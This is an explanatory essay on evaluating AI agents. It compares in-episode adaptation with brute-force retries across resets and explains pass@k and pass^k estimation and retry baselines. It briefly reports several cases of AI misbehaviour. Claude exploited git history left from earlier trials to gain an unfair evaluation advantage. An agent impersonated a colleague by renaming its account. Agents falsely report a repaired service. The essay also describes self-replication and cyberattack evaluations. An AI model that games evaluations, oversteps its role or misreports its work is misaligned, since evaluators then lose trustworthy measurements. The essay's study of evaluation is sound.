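# Adaptation Within an Episode and Brute-Force Retry in AI Agent Evaluations

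## Episodes, resets and attempts in agent evaluations

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by acting on something outside itself, such as a computer's command line, a website or a company database. The model only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, reports the results to the model, stores any memory the agent has and limits time and cost. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses, so *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, treats the model and its harness together as the agent.

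An agent evaluation gives an agent a task and checks whether it completed it. The result is harder to interpret when the agent meets an obstacle, meaning something that makes its current plan fail but leaves another way to finish the task. The agent may work out what went wrong and carry on. Or it may fail, and the evaluator may restart it from scratch ten or a hundred times until one attempt succeeds. Evaluators can report either result as "solved", but the two are evidence for different things.

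### How one attempt runs

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and a task consists of an instruction and a starting state of that environment. An episode is one continuous attempt at the task, from the starting state until the agent stops or is stopped.

Within an episode, the agent works in turns. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which concerns agents that write programs a checker can prove correct, the agent receives the conversation so far and must answer with exactly one action. The environment executes the action and adds the result to the conversation. The agent has 20 turns, and a turn without a usable action still counts toward the limit. The episode ends when the agent signals that it has finished, runs out of turns, or submits a program that passes the proof check.

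Because the conversation keeps growing, the model can still see an error message from turn 3 at turn 4. This means it can learn from a failure within an episode. The record of all the actions and observations is the episode's trajectory.

At the end of an attempt, a test called a verifier determines whether it succeeded. A good verifier does not rely on what the agent says about its own work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, gives the example of an agent that announces "Your flight has been booked". The attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of copied websites for testing agents, applies the same idea more strictly. Its verifier uses records of the database from before and after the episode, which the agent does not control.

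A reset then returns the environment to its starting state and usually erases the agent's memory of the attempt. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) prescribes wiping and refilling the environment for every attempt. An episode that follows a reset and uses nothing from earlier episodes is an independent retry.

Evaluation reports use different terms for these concepts. Anthropic calls an episode a trial, and Krsteski and colleagues also use "rollout". In *Inspect AI*, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the setting for repeated attempts is called "epochs". *Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses "episode" for one runnable instance of a task, with its own data and hidden grader, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the traced history of a single error within a run. In January 2026, the US standards agency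 NIST was still asking, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which terms the field should standardize. It is therefore safer to check what the evaluator restarted, and what the agent still knew afterwards, than to rely on the label.

### The web service with the moved file

Suppose a company's web service is down, and an agent has to restore it by correcting a configuration file. A recent upgrade moved the file, but the documentation still gives the old path. The verifier is a script that sends the service a request and checks for a proper reply.

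In one evaluation, the agent runs a single episode. It tries to open the documented path and gets a "no such file" error. It then searches the disk for the file's name, finds the file in its new place, corrects the setting and restarts the service, and the script gets its reply. This is in-episode recovery, which means reaching the goal after a failure without a reset. It also meets the stricter standard of in-episode adaptation, because the agent used what the failure revealed to change what it did next. It learned that the file was not at the documented path, so it looked elsewhere.

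In another evaluation, a different agent runs twenty episodes. In nineteen of them it tries the documented path, gets the same error and wastes its remaining steps, perhaps by opening the same path again or creating an empty file there. After each failure the evaluator resets the server, and the next episode begins with the file still in its unexpected place and the agent with no memory of the error. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the episodes vary. In the twentieth, the agent happens to try the right path first, corrects the setting, restarts the service and passes.

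The verifier gives both agents the same verdict. But the agent never met the obstacle in the twentieth episode, so that episode contains no recovery. Someone who read only that trajectory would see a clean, competent repair. The nineteen failures show that the agent succeeded through repeated attempts, and a report that calls the task "solved" may leave them out.

The second agent's success still counts. Someone who can restore the server from a snapshot, has a script to identify the run that worked, and is willing to pay for twenty runs ends up with a working service. This requires a resettable setting, meaning one whose starting state can be restored. In a persistent setting, the effects of nineteen failed repairs would stay on the server.

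### Why evaluators reset

Without resets, evaluators could hardly compare agents, because if one agent corrects the configuration file, the next finds a service that already works. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore tell benchmark builders to clear all old data and state before each new task. They cite KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors, which left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where agents could read them.

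In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the log of changes to a code project, left behind by previous trials. Had the same thing happened with the web service, the agent in the fourth episode could have learned where the file was from a note left in the third. The fourth episode would then not be an independent retry, and its success would be weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds when starting fresh. Shared conditions can also lower scores. Anthropic warns that episodes are not independent when they fail because the same machine ran short of memory, so it is a mistake to count them as separate failures of the agent.

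Resets also let evaluators repeat a measurement, which matters because a single run is a poor guide to how an agent performs. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers report that the same agent frequently produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. They ran each task five times and warn that one successful run may reflect luck.

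How much luck matters depends on the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit evaluator METR reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries can change the verdict only on tasks with mixed results, and a single success does not show whether the agent succeeds on a task reliably or only sometimes.

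The remaining reason is speed. METR launches six independent runs per task, around 1,000 in all, and estimates that they should in theory take about a day. This is feasible only because the runs can happen in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, which also means the agent can't learn in one run from its failure in another.

Some restarts fix problems with the evaluation and are not retries in the sense that matters for the web service. METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure broke or a task needed fixing, and AISI's evaluation software has a separate setting for retrying after an error. Such restarts are legitimate, and skipping them can also distort results. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them a model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent, after which the harness output a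 final answer that no agent had written. Those runs provide little evidence of how well the agents handled the task. Restarts should follow the same rule that *WebHarbor* sets for its reviewing model, which may report a task error only for a concrete defect that makes the task impossible, never for an agent's mistake.

The harness can also hide restarts. If a script relaunched the model on a fresh copy of the server whenever the service check failed, the second agent's twenty episodes would look like one long attempt from the outside.

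### Turning many attempts into one result

When an agent runs several episodes per task, evaluators need a rule for summarizing the results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran each agent about eight times on each task and reported averages. By averaging, the agent with one success in twenty on the web service scores 5%. Two other measures apply to a whole batch of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The batch of twenty counts as a success by the pass@k standard and a failure by the pass^k standard. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent.

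Counting successful attempts can show a difference between two models that have both solved a task. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to solve a simulated attack on a corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, twice as often as the first.

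Even the counts don't show how the successful attempts went. An agent that gets through 32 steps has quite possibly met a few obstacles and recovered from them, but only the trajectories could confirm this. Anthropic generally advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. That is sensible for checking whether the service runs again, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can adapt needs to measure the path. Anthropic also urges evaluators to read the transcripts, which is indispensable for this purpose.

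### What recovery is evidence for

People who assess AI risk want to know how far an agent could get without human help, which depends partly on whether it can handle surprises. As early as 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and "adapt to novel challenges they encounter in the wild" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They called these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation.

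A companion essay by a researcher from the same team, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, tried to turn the idea into test tasks. Some closely resemble the web service: fixing a small bug in a browsing tool, or getting a half-working installation running when its software packages conflict. The author argued that a system would face much larger obstacles in surviving on its own, so failing these tasks would be strong evidence that it could not survive.

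AISI's *RepliBench*, a later set of tests for self-replication, reported its headline results as pass@10. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. This generous scoring suits AISI's purpose, which was to support the claim that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself. Failing all ten attempts is stronger evidence of inability than failing one. High pass@10 scores are much weaker evidence that a model can replicate itself. An agent that completes a task in only about one attempt in fifteen has an even chance of at least one success in ten, but it would not be expected to complete a long chain of such tasks unaided.

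The International AI Safety Report 2026 listed failure to recover from simple errors among the reasons fully autonomous cyberattacks remained limited, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. AISI's results with Mythos Preview came only months later and make that limit look much less firm, at least for weakly defended networks. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attempt used up some of the model's budget but had no other consequence.

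Direct evidence on recovery is limited. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growing length of the tasks that agents can complete partly to a better ability to adapt to mistakes. They sorted failed runs by cause and found that repeating failed actions accounted for 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. However, the samples are small, both models are now old, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. Studying failed runs also misses most recoveries, because an agent that gets past an obstacle usually completes the task.

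Evaluators can use failed runs to check whether the agents had a chance to recover. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An evaluator who wants to credit an agent with adapting therefore has to look at what it did after such evidence appeared.

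## Deciding what counts as adapting to an obstacle

"Retry" can mean that an agent runs a failed command again, that it tries a different command, or that an evaluator wipes the server and starts over. Two questions separate these cases. Does the environment keep the effects of the failed try? And does what the failure revealed change the next try? Either answer can go with either answer to the other question, so there are four kinds of second try. In the web-service example, where an upgrade moved the configuration file, they look like this:

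| | The failure informs the next try | The failure does not inform the next try |
|---|---|---|
| State kept | In-episode adaptation: after the "no such file" error, the agent searches the disk for the file | Repetition in place: the agent opens the documented path again |
| State reset | Carried lesson: a new episode starts on a restored server, with a note that the documented path is wrong | Independent retry: a new episode starts on a restored server, with no trace of the error |

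Agents that write notes for their own later episodes belong in the lower left cell. Their attempts are not independent, so pass@k does not describe them.

Repeating the same action in place keeps the state but is not adaptation, even when it works. If the file sat on a network drive that took a minute to connect, opening the same path five times might succeed, but the agent would have recovered without learning anything from the error.

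Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, use a similar standard. They changed the environments of command-line tasks so that a strategy that used to work no longer did, for example by making a folder read-only. They count an agent as adapting if it revises the affected strategy and completes the original task, by whatever route. Their annotations also separate actions that retry a failed approach from actions that revise it. Agents that noticed a change did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something had changed in about 80% of episodes, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

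An evaluator can't always tell adaptation from brute-force retry by checking whether the agent typed the same command twice. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) study what agents do when a call to an outside tool times out. The tool may or may not have carried out the request, so sending it again could do the job twice, and not sending it could leave the job undone. They count a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first request never ran, or if the request carries a key that guarantees the tool won't execute it twice. An agent that checks the log, finds no trace of the first request and sends an identical one has used what it learned from the failure.

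A single good decision of this kind is weak evidence, though, because the choice can depend on how the options are worded. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when Liu and colleagues added a spare key described as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they called the spare an "Alternative key string".

### What the evaluator supplies

The second agent in the web-service example succeeded once in twenty episodes, with a lot of help from the evaluator. The evaluator restored the server after each failure, so half-finished repairs didn't interfere with later attempts. The evaluator also erased the agent's memory, which can help because an agent that has spent thirty steps assuming the file must be at the documented path starts the next episode without that assumption.

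The verifier then picked out the successful repair. In pass@k scoring, as *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes it, the verifier marks every response, so the agent never has to identify the correct one. Without the script that checks the service, someone would have to check twenty finished repairs, several of which might end with the agent confidently reporting that the site is back up.

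Some evaluations supply only part of this help and describe the result as recovery. In a web-browsing benchmark in *Sentry* (2026), an agent whose action is rejected stays at the correct point in the task and may try again. The agent has to find a better action, but the benchmark has already detected the mistake and prevented its consequences. *CAX-Agent* (2026) covers agents that write scripts for engineering simulations, and one of its configurations allows a first attempt and up to three forced retries. The model diagnoses the error from the log and repairs the script itself, but the harness controls whether it keeps trying.

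An evaluator who offers help can at least report how much the help added. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) gives agents feedback after a rejected submission and allows two more, but reports success on the first submission separately. An agent built from the Prime Agent framework and the model DeepSeek V4 Flash passed on its first submission 57.7% of the time and on its second or third another 3.7%. In 28.9% of cases, the run ended without a pass before the agent had used all three submissions. The combined success rate of 61.4% would not show how little the retries added or how often they went unused.

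An agent recovering alone gets none of this. It must notice without a scripted cue that something has gone wrong, then decide whether to persist or change course. It must also deal with the effects of its failure. If it created an empty file at the documented path in step 4, that file is still there in step 12, and the path now appears to work.

### Three views of a success that took many attempts

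People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the second agent "can" repair the service. On the outcome view, it can, because the number of attempts doesn't matter if the task gets done. A correct proof, for example, is still correct if the prover threw away nineteen wrong ones. The view is also practical because an evaluator can apply it without any theory of what the agent was doing. And it suits the study of dangerous abilities, where an attacker may need only one success.

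Chollet (2019), the main critic of judging systems by outcomes, accepts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance on a task is the right measure if the end goal is to handle that task as specified. He objects to treating that performance as a sign of broader ability, such as handling situations that the system's creator did not plan for.

Chollet's alternative, the efficiency view, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, allowing for how far the task departs from what it already knows. He argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough data. For example, a table could store an appropriate action for a vast number of game situations and, in a new situation, look up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data,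 it could play any video game well while having almost no ability to generalize. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet was writing about training data, but the argument also applies to retries, which likewise use experience to achieve success. Independent retries use it especially inefficiently, since the agent keeps none of it. Of the three views, the efficiency view is the most useful for predicting how an agent will handle an untested obstacle. An agent that found the moved file after one error has shown a way of dealing with missing files, while one that hit on the right path in its twentieth episode has shown only that it sometimes guesses that path.

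Prior knowledge complicates this view, however. If a model's training data included the release notes for the upgrade, the model might go straight to the new location and look extremely efficient without adapting to anything. Chollet insists that evaluators control for prior knowledge, but that is hard with a commercial model whose training data is secret. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. Without settling that question, evaluators can still count how many times an agent fails before it finds another way. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in Chollet's line of work, scores agents partly by how few actions they take.

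On the setting view, retries count exactly where the real setting allows them. Twenty episodes are a fair test if the owner has snapshots and a checking script, but not if the owner has a single live server and no backup. Boyi Wei and colleagues make the same distinction for hacking agents. Much of the dispute then becomes factual and depends on whether the user can restore the starting state, whether there is a reliable test for success, and whether anyone will notice the failures and step in.

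One drawback is that an agent no longer has a single level of ability. Another is that the line between persistent and resettable settings is blurry. An intruder who gets one chance at a company's live system, which is persistent, may be able to install the same software at home and do most of the work on that resettable copy, failing a thousand times before attacking the live system once.

Still, this is the best starting point for judging a reported success, because the reader can use it to decide what other evidence to ask for. If the user can retry, the outcome view is right and the remaining issue is cost. The reader learns little from a success that took twenty restarts when the user can't retry, and needs to know what the agent does after a failure, so the efficiency view is the relevant one.

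### Enough attempts solve any finite task

The outcome view needs some limit on the number of attempts, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step offers five actions, and only one sequence of actions works. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/5)¹⁰, or once in 9,765,625 attempts on average. About 45 million attempts would give it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

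The same holds for any task with a solution of finite length, provided that the agent has some chance of taking each necessary action, someone keeps restoring the starting state, and a verifier can recognize success. If the number of attempts doesn't matter, a random number generator can do every such task, so saying that an agent can do one is uninformative. An agent with no chance of taking a necessary action, such as one that always opens the documented path, will fail however many episodes it gets. *CAX-Agent* removed randomness from its model's output as far as its settings allowed, so a retry that ignored the error log would tend to produce the same script again.

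Defenders of the outcome view can reasonably reply that real agents need far fewer attempts than random guessing would. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each step had offered only five actions, one of them correct, a random agent would have needed about 2 × 10²² attempts on average to succeed once.

Some philosophers describe the growth of human knowledge as variation and selection, like evolution. Critics answer that people don't generate hypotheses at random. Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, defend the comparison with evolution but agree that heuristics direct much of the variation. A language model's guesses are also far from random and reflect real competence, because training has made some commands much more likely than others.

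But the agent had this competence before it met the obstacle. The competence explains why the agent makes good guesses, but it doesn't show that the agent can use a failure to make a better one. The reply also contradicts the claim that the number of attempts is irrelevant. If agents deserve credit because they need ten attempts where random guessing would need 10²², then the number of attempts is part of the result and belongs in the report.

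The ten-step task also shows how much an environment can help an agent that learns nothing. Suppose the environment refuses each wrong action immediately, without harm, and keeps all progress. The random agent then needs five tries per step on average, or about 50 actions in total. An agent that remembers refused actions and doesn't repeat them needs about 30. If each refusal instead sends this second agent back to the start with its notes intact, it needs about 21 episodes.

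Keeping the progress therefore reduces nearly ten million attempts to 50 actions, and remembering the refusals saves only 20 more. In such a forgiving environment, an agent can recover repeatedly without adapting. The web-browsing benchmark in *Sentry* is similarly forgiving, since a rejected action uses up only part of the agent's budget. Recovery there would be better evidence of adaptation if the evaluator also reported how an agent performs with the same number of tries but no information from its failures.

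### Trial and error as a form of adaptation

An older line of thought treats trial and error as the basic form of adaptation, not as the alternative it has seemed so far. In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist Ashby (1952) called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the limits of healthy functioning. He rejected the idea that an animal adapts when it "responds correctly", because "correctly" would only mean doing what the experimenter thinks it should.

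Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate how aimless change can produce such behaviour. It had four magnets that influenced one another through electrical connections. Whenever a magnet swung too far from its central position, a switch moved to another setting of the connections, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switching stopped when the magnets settled. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. In a demonstration with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the machine went through three failed settings before a fourth made it stable again.

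This resembles brute force, but the trials are not independent because nobody resets the homeostat between them. Each trial starts wherever the last failure left the magnets, and the final setting has to work from there. The failure also affects what is tried next, but only minimally. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, the next trial is not better than the last "but only different". An agent that answered a "no such file" error by running some other command at random would meet the same standard. This is adaptation in the weakest sense, because the failure changes the agent's next action without guiding it. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent will handle new obstacles should also require the next action to depend on what the error revealed.

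Ashby's favourite natural example, Jennings's account of *Stentor*, comes closer. *Stentor* is a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. When a cloud of carmine particles reaches it, it bends aside. If that fails, it reverses the water current that carries the particles, and then it contracts into its tube. When it comes out and meets more carmine, it contracts immediately instead of bending, and eventually it breaks loose and swims away. The particles are the same, but the animal's response depends on what has already failed. If a reset erased its memory, it would go back to bending every time.

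The reviewer in The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry*, who admires Ashby's work, calls his definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that it departs from the usual sense. The definition is broad enough to include sweating in the heat. But Ashby did not support the unlimited outcome view. He wrote that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure", and illustrated this with a calculation. If a random setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine tries ten settings per second, finding a setting that suits twenty environments at once would take 3.2 billion centuries. He proposed letting parts of the system adapt separately and keep their gains, much as the ten-step task becomes easy once the environment keeps progress.

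He also saw that the method fails where a single step can be fatal. If some position of the magnets had released a spring that wrecked the arrangement, the homeostat would have done nothing to avoid that position.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built that weakness into a ranking of creatures, the "Tower of Generate-and-Test", in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarizes its lower floors. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. This works, the roboticist Winfield (2007) writes in *walterian creatures*, provided they don't get eaten while testing a bad idea. Popperian creatures can test options internally and discard the bad ones before acting. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this "permits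 our hypotheses to die in our stead" (as worded in Kerr's 2006 blog summary of Dennett).

Independent retries sit on the bottom floor of Dennett's tower of generate-and-test. Each episode is like a short-lived individual that cannot learn from the others, and the verifier acts as the selecting environment. The agent that reads the error and searches the disk is at least Skinnerian. A Popperian agent might remember that upgrades often move configuration files, check the location first and never meet the error. Counting recoveries can therefore understate adaptation, because the most capable agent may have nothing to recover from. To observe recovery, an evaluator has to use obstacles that the agent could not have foreseen, and should not mark an agent down for avoiding a foreseeable one.

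### The agent or the agent plus its selector

Selection among random variants can produce adaptation, as it does in evolution. If twenty independent episodes and a verifier produce a working repair, something has arguably adapted to the moved file, but it is hard to say what.

Ashby's treatment of training offers a way to decide. He argued that a trainer who follows fixed rules is part of the experiment's machinery, and that an obedient assistant or an automatic device could take the trainer's place. He acted as the trainer himself in an experiment with the homeostat. Whenever he pushed one magnet and a second one moved the same way, he forced a third to an extreme position, which made the machine switch its settings. After two such punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, as he wanted, and it did so again in the next two tests. The machine and its trainer together formed the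 adapting system, but the result of the adaptation was stored in the machine's settings.

With independent retries, the agent is the same after the twentieth episode as it was before the first, and in a twenty-first it would probably open the documented path again. The evaluator has a repaired server and a record of the run that worked. So the system that adapted is the agent plus its selector, and everything it learned is stored in the selector. Chollet makes a related point when he says that if an engineer writes the solution to an intelligence test into a program, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. A retried agent deserves more credit than that program, because the verifier in the web-service example can only recognize a good repair after the agent has produced it, so both contribute to the result.

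This division hardly matters to a user who will run the agent with the same verifier and snapshots, because they need to know the success rate of the whole combination. It matters a great deal to someone who will run the agent on a live server without that verifier and those snapshots.

The boundary between the agent's work and the evaluator's can also move, because a capable agent might do within a single episode everything that the evaluator did for the other agent. It could copy the server's configuration into a scratch environment, write its own check for a working service, try twenty repairs there and apply the one that passed. Noticing that direct repair was failing and building a safe place to experiment would be sophisticated adaptation, even if the twenty trials were fairly blind.

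Adaptation is hard to judge when the harness takes part in the recovery. If the harness counts as part of the agent, as it does for Krsteski and colleagues, then so does the selector in a harness that restores snapshots and relaunches the model. That is a reasonable way to describe a product, but "the agent recovered" could then mean either that the model worked out where a file had gone or that a script kept restarting a model that never worked it out. A report on such a system should state which component detected the failure, which restored the state and which chose the final result.

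## Calculating the success that retries alone would produce

The second agent in the web-service example repaired the server once in twenty episodes. Before crediting an agent with recovery for such a result, an evaluator needs to know the retry baseline, which is the success rate that independent retries would reach with the same resources. Matching the resources takes some care, but the evaluator can calculate the success rate for a given number of attempts using only the number of episodes run on each task and the number that succeeded.

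### From ten episodes to an estimate

Suppose an evaluator runs a third agent on the web service for ten independent episodes, and three succeed. To estimate the chance that a batch of k attempts contains at least one success, most evaluators use a formula from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex:

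pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of episodes the evaluator ran, c is the number that succeeded, and k is the batch size, which can't be larger than n. C(n, k), read "n choose k", is the number of ways to pick k episodes out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k episodes that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible batches with no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one.

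For jobs where the agent has to succeed every time, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed the counterpart:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of possible batches in which every episode succeeded.

An evaluator who records three successes in ten episodes could truthfully report 92% or 0.8%, depending on the metric. Pass@1 is 30%. Of the 120 ways to pick three episodes from the ten, 35 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Of the 252 ways to pick five, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 92%. Only one of the 120 sets of three contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%.

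If p is the agent's true success rate on a task, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. Substituting the measured 30% for p gives 66% for three attempts and 83% for five, but Chen and colleagues show that this method gives estimates that are too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so measuring too high a rate raises the estimate by less than measuring too low a rate by the same amount lowers it. For pass^k, the corresponding substitution gives estimates that are too high on average. Here it gives 0.3³, or 2.7%, while the unbiased estimate is 0.8%.

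An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. Five attempts would succeed at least once 29% of the time at the low end of that range and more than 99% of the time at the high end. So the 92% estimate is nearly worthless for this one task. A benchmark average is more reliable because errors on many tasks partly cancel out.

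The formula is also unreliable when k is close to n. If fewer than k episodes failed, it returns 100%, because every possible batch of k includes a success. The third agent's pass@8 is therefore 100%, although an agent with a true rate of 30% would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The second agent's pass@20 is also 100%, but if its true rate is 5%, all twenty episodes in a new batch would fail 36% of the time.

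At the other extreme, an agent with no successes scores zero for every k. But no successes in ten episodes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and at that rate the agent would almost certainly succeed at least once in twenty attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore treats a reasonably large n, relative to k, as one of the formula's two critical assumptions. Chen and colleagues generated 200 samples per problem and used values of k no higher than 100.

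### Attempts that leave nothing behind

The other critical assumption is that the episodes are independent. The formulas don't account for the order of the episodes and treat any k of them as equivalent to k new ones. This is reasonable only if every episode had the same chance of success, which requires that earlier attempts left nothing behind that could affect later ones.

Suppose the third agent's three successes all came after a note left during a failed episode gave the file's new location. The formula would still give 71% for three attempts, although three properly reset attempts might well all fail. Leftover damage makes the formula understate what clean retries would achieve. For example, if the first failure corrupts the configuration file, that makes the task harder in later episodes.

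Resetting an agent does not necessarily undo its changes to the environment. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", messaged someone else and waited for the rest of the run. If an evaluator then erased only the agent's memory, the next attempt would start with the account still misnamed. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs.

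In 56 of the runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that restoring a checkpoint would replay. When evaluators save time by retrying from a checkpoint partway through an episode, the checkpoint may already contain the bad plan. All the retries then share it and tend to fail together, so twenty of them may be worth little more than one. Retries from the start of the episode avoid this problem.

*Beyond Pass@k* also warns against the cruder mistake of using the number of test cases for a single submission as n. If an evaluator runs ten checks on one repaired server and three pass, the formula gives 71%, as before, but the result is meaningless because there was only one attempt.

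### Why the baseline needs a separate calculation for each task

Most published results are averages over a benchmark. Calculating the retry baseline from such an average overstates the baseline, often by a lot.

If an agent has a 20% chance of success on every task, four attempts will solve an average of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of tasks. If it instead has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is still 20%, but four attempts will solve 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 44% overall. More retries cannot raise that figure above 50%, whereas in the first case they would eventually solve every task.

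The difference could reverse a conclusion about recovery. If the agent solved 50% of the tasks in single long episodes that each cost as much as four short ones, the first calculation would make it look worse than blind retrying and the second would make it look better.

The error always goes in this direction because the curve flattens as the success rate rises, which is also why the shortcut is biased. Most retries on easy tasks are wasted, because the agent would have solved those tasks anyway, and they can't help with the impossible ones. Calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging the results avoids the error. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a benchmark's pass@k as the average of separate curves, one for each problem.

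The table compares measured results on real benchmarks with what the average alone would predict if all tasks were equally hard, and the gaps are large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported problem in real open-source software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results after four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. The first-attempt rates come from noze's article about the release, *GPT-6 Astra*.

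| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Prediction from the average | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 88% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 99% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 4 | 96% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 4 | over 99.9% | 99.2% |

Three retries raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by about 13 percentage points, whereas an evaluator using the average would have expected 40. The model failed all three retries on many of the tasks it failed the first time.

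Calculating pass^k from the average success rate has the opposite error, making agents look less consistent than they are. GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, it would have a 2% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task. Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of about 25%, because GPT-4o got some of the easier tasks right nearly every time.

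### Selection measured in bits

An evaluator can also use the success rate to calculate how much information, in bits, the verifier contributed to a result. One bit cuts a set of equally likely possibilities in half. If an agent succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, picking out the successful attempt takes ten halvings, so the verifier contributed 10 bits. In general, for a success rate of p, the verifier contributes log₂(1/p) bits.

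By this measure, the verifier contributed 4.3 bits to the second agent's repair of the web service, where one attempt in twenty succeeds, and 1.7 bits to each of the third agent's repairs, where three in ten succeed. It contributes nothing when an agent always succeeds. The random agent in the ten-step task has one chance in 9,765,625 of succeeding, so the verifier contributes 23 bits, which is all the information needed to specify the solution.

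Chen and colleagues report the rates at which Codex solved three of their programming problems: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The tests contributed 0.15 bits to solving the first problem, so that success was almost entirely due to the model. They contributed 7.6 bits to solving the third, which the model would have a 39% chance of solving in a hundred attempts.

An evaluator can compare retries with hints by measuring the information each supplies in bits. Suppose the configuration file could be in any of 1,024 places, all equally likely. Telling the agent the right one gives it 10 bits. If the agent instead guesses in a fresh episode each time until the service check passes, selecting the successful episode supplies the same 10 bits. An evaluator who would not call a repair unaided after such a hint has no good reason to call it unaided after these retries.

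But bits measure information and are a poor guide to how many episodes are needed, because each additional bit doubles the expected number. Getting 10 bits takes about a thousand episodes, and 20 bits about a million. Bits also don't measure how sophisticated the verifier is, since a ten-line script can supply 20 bits if someone runs it often enough.

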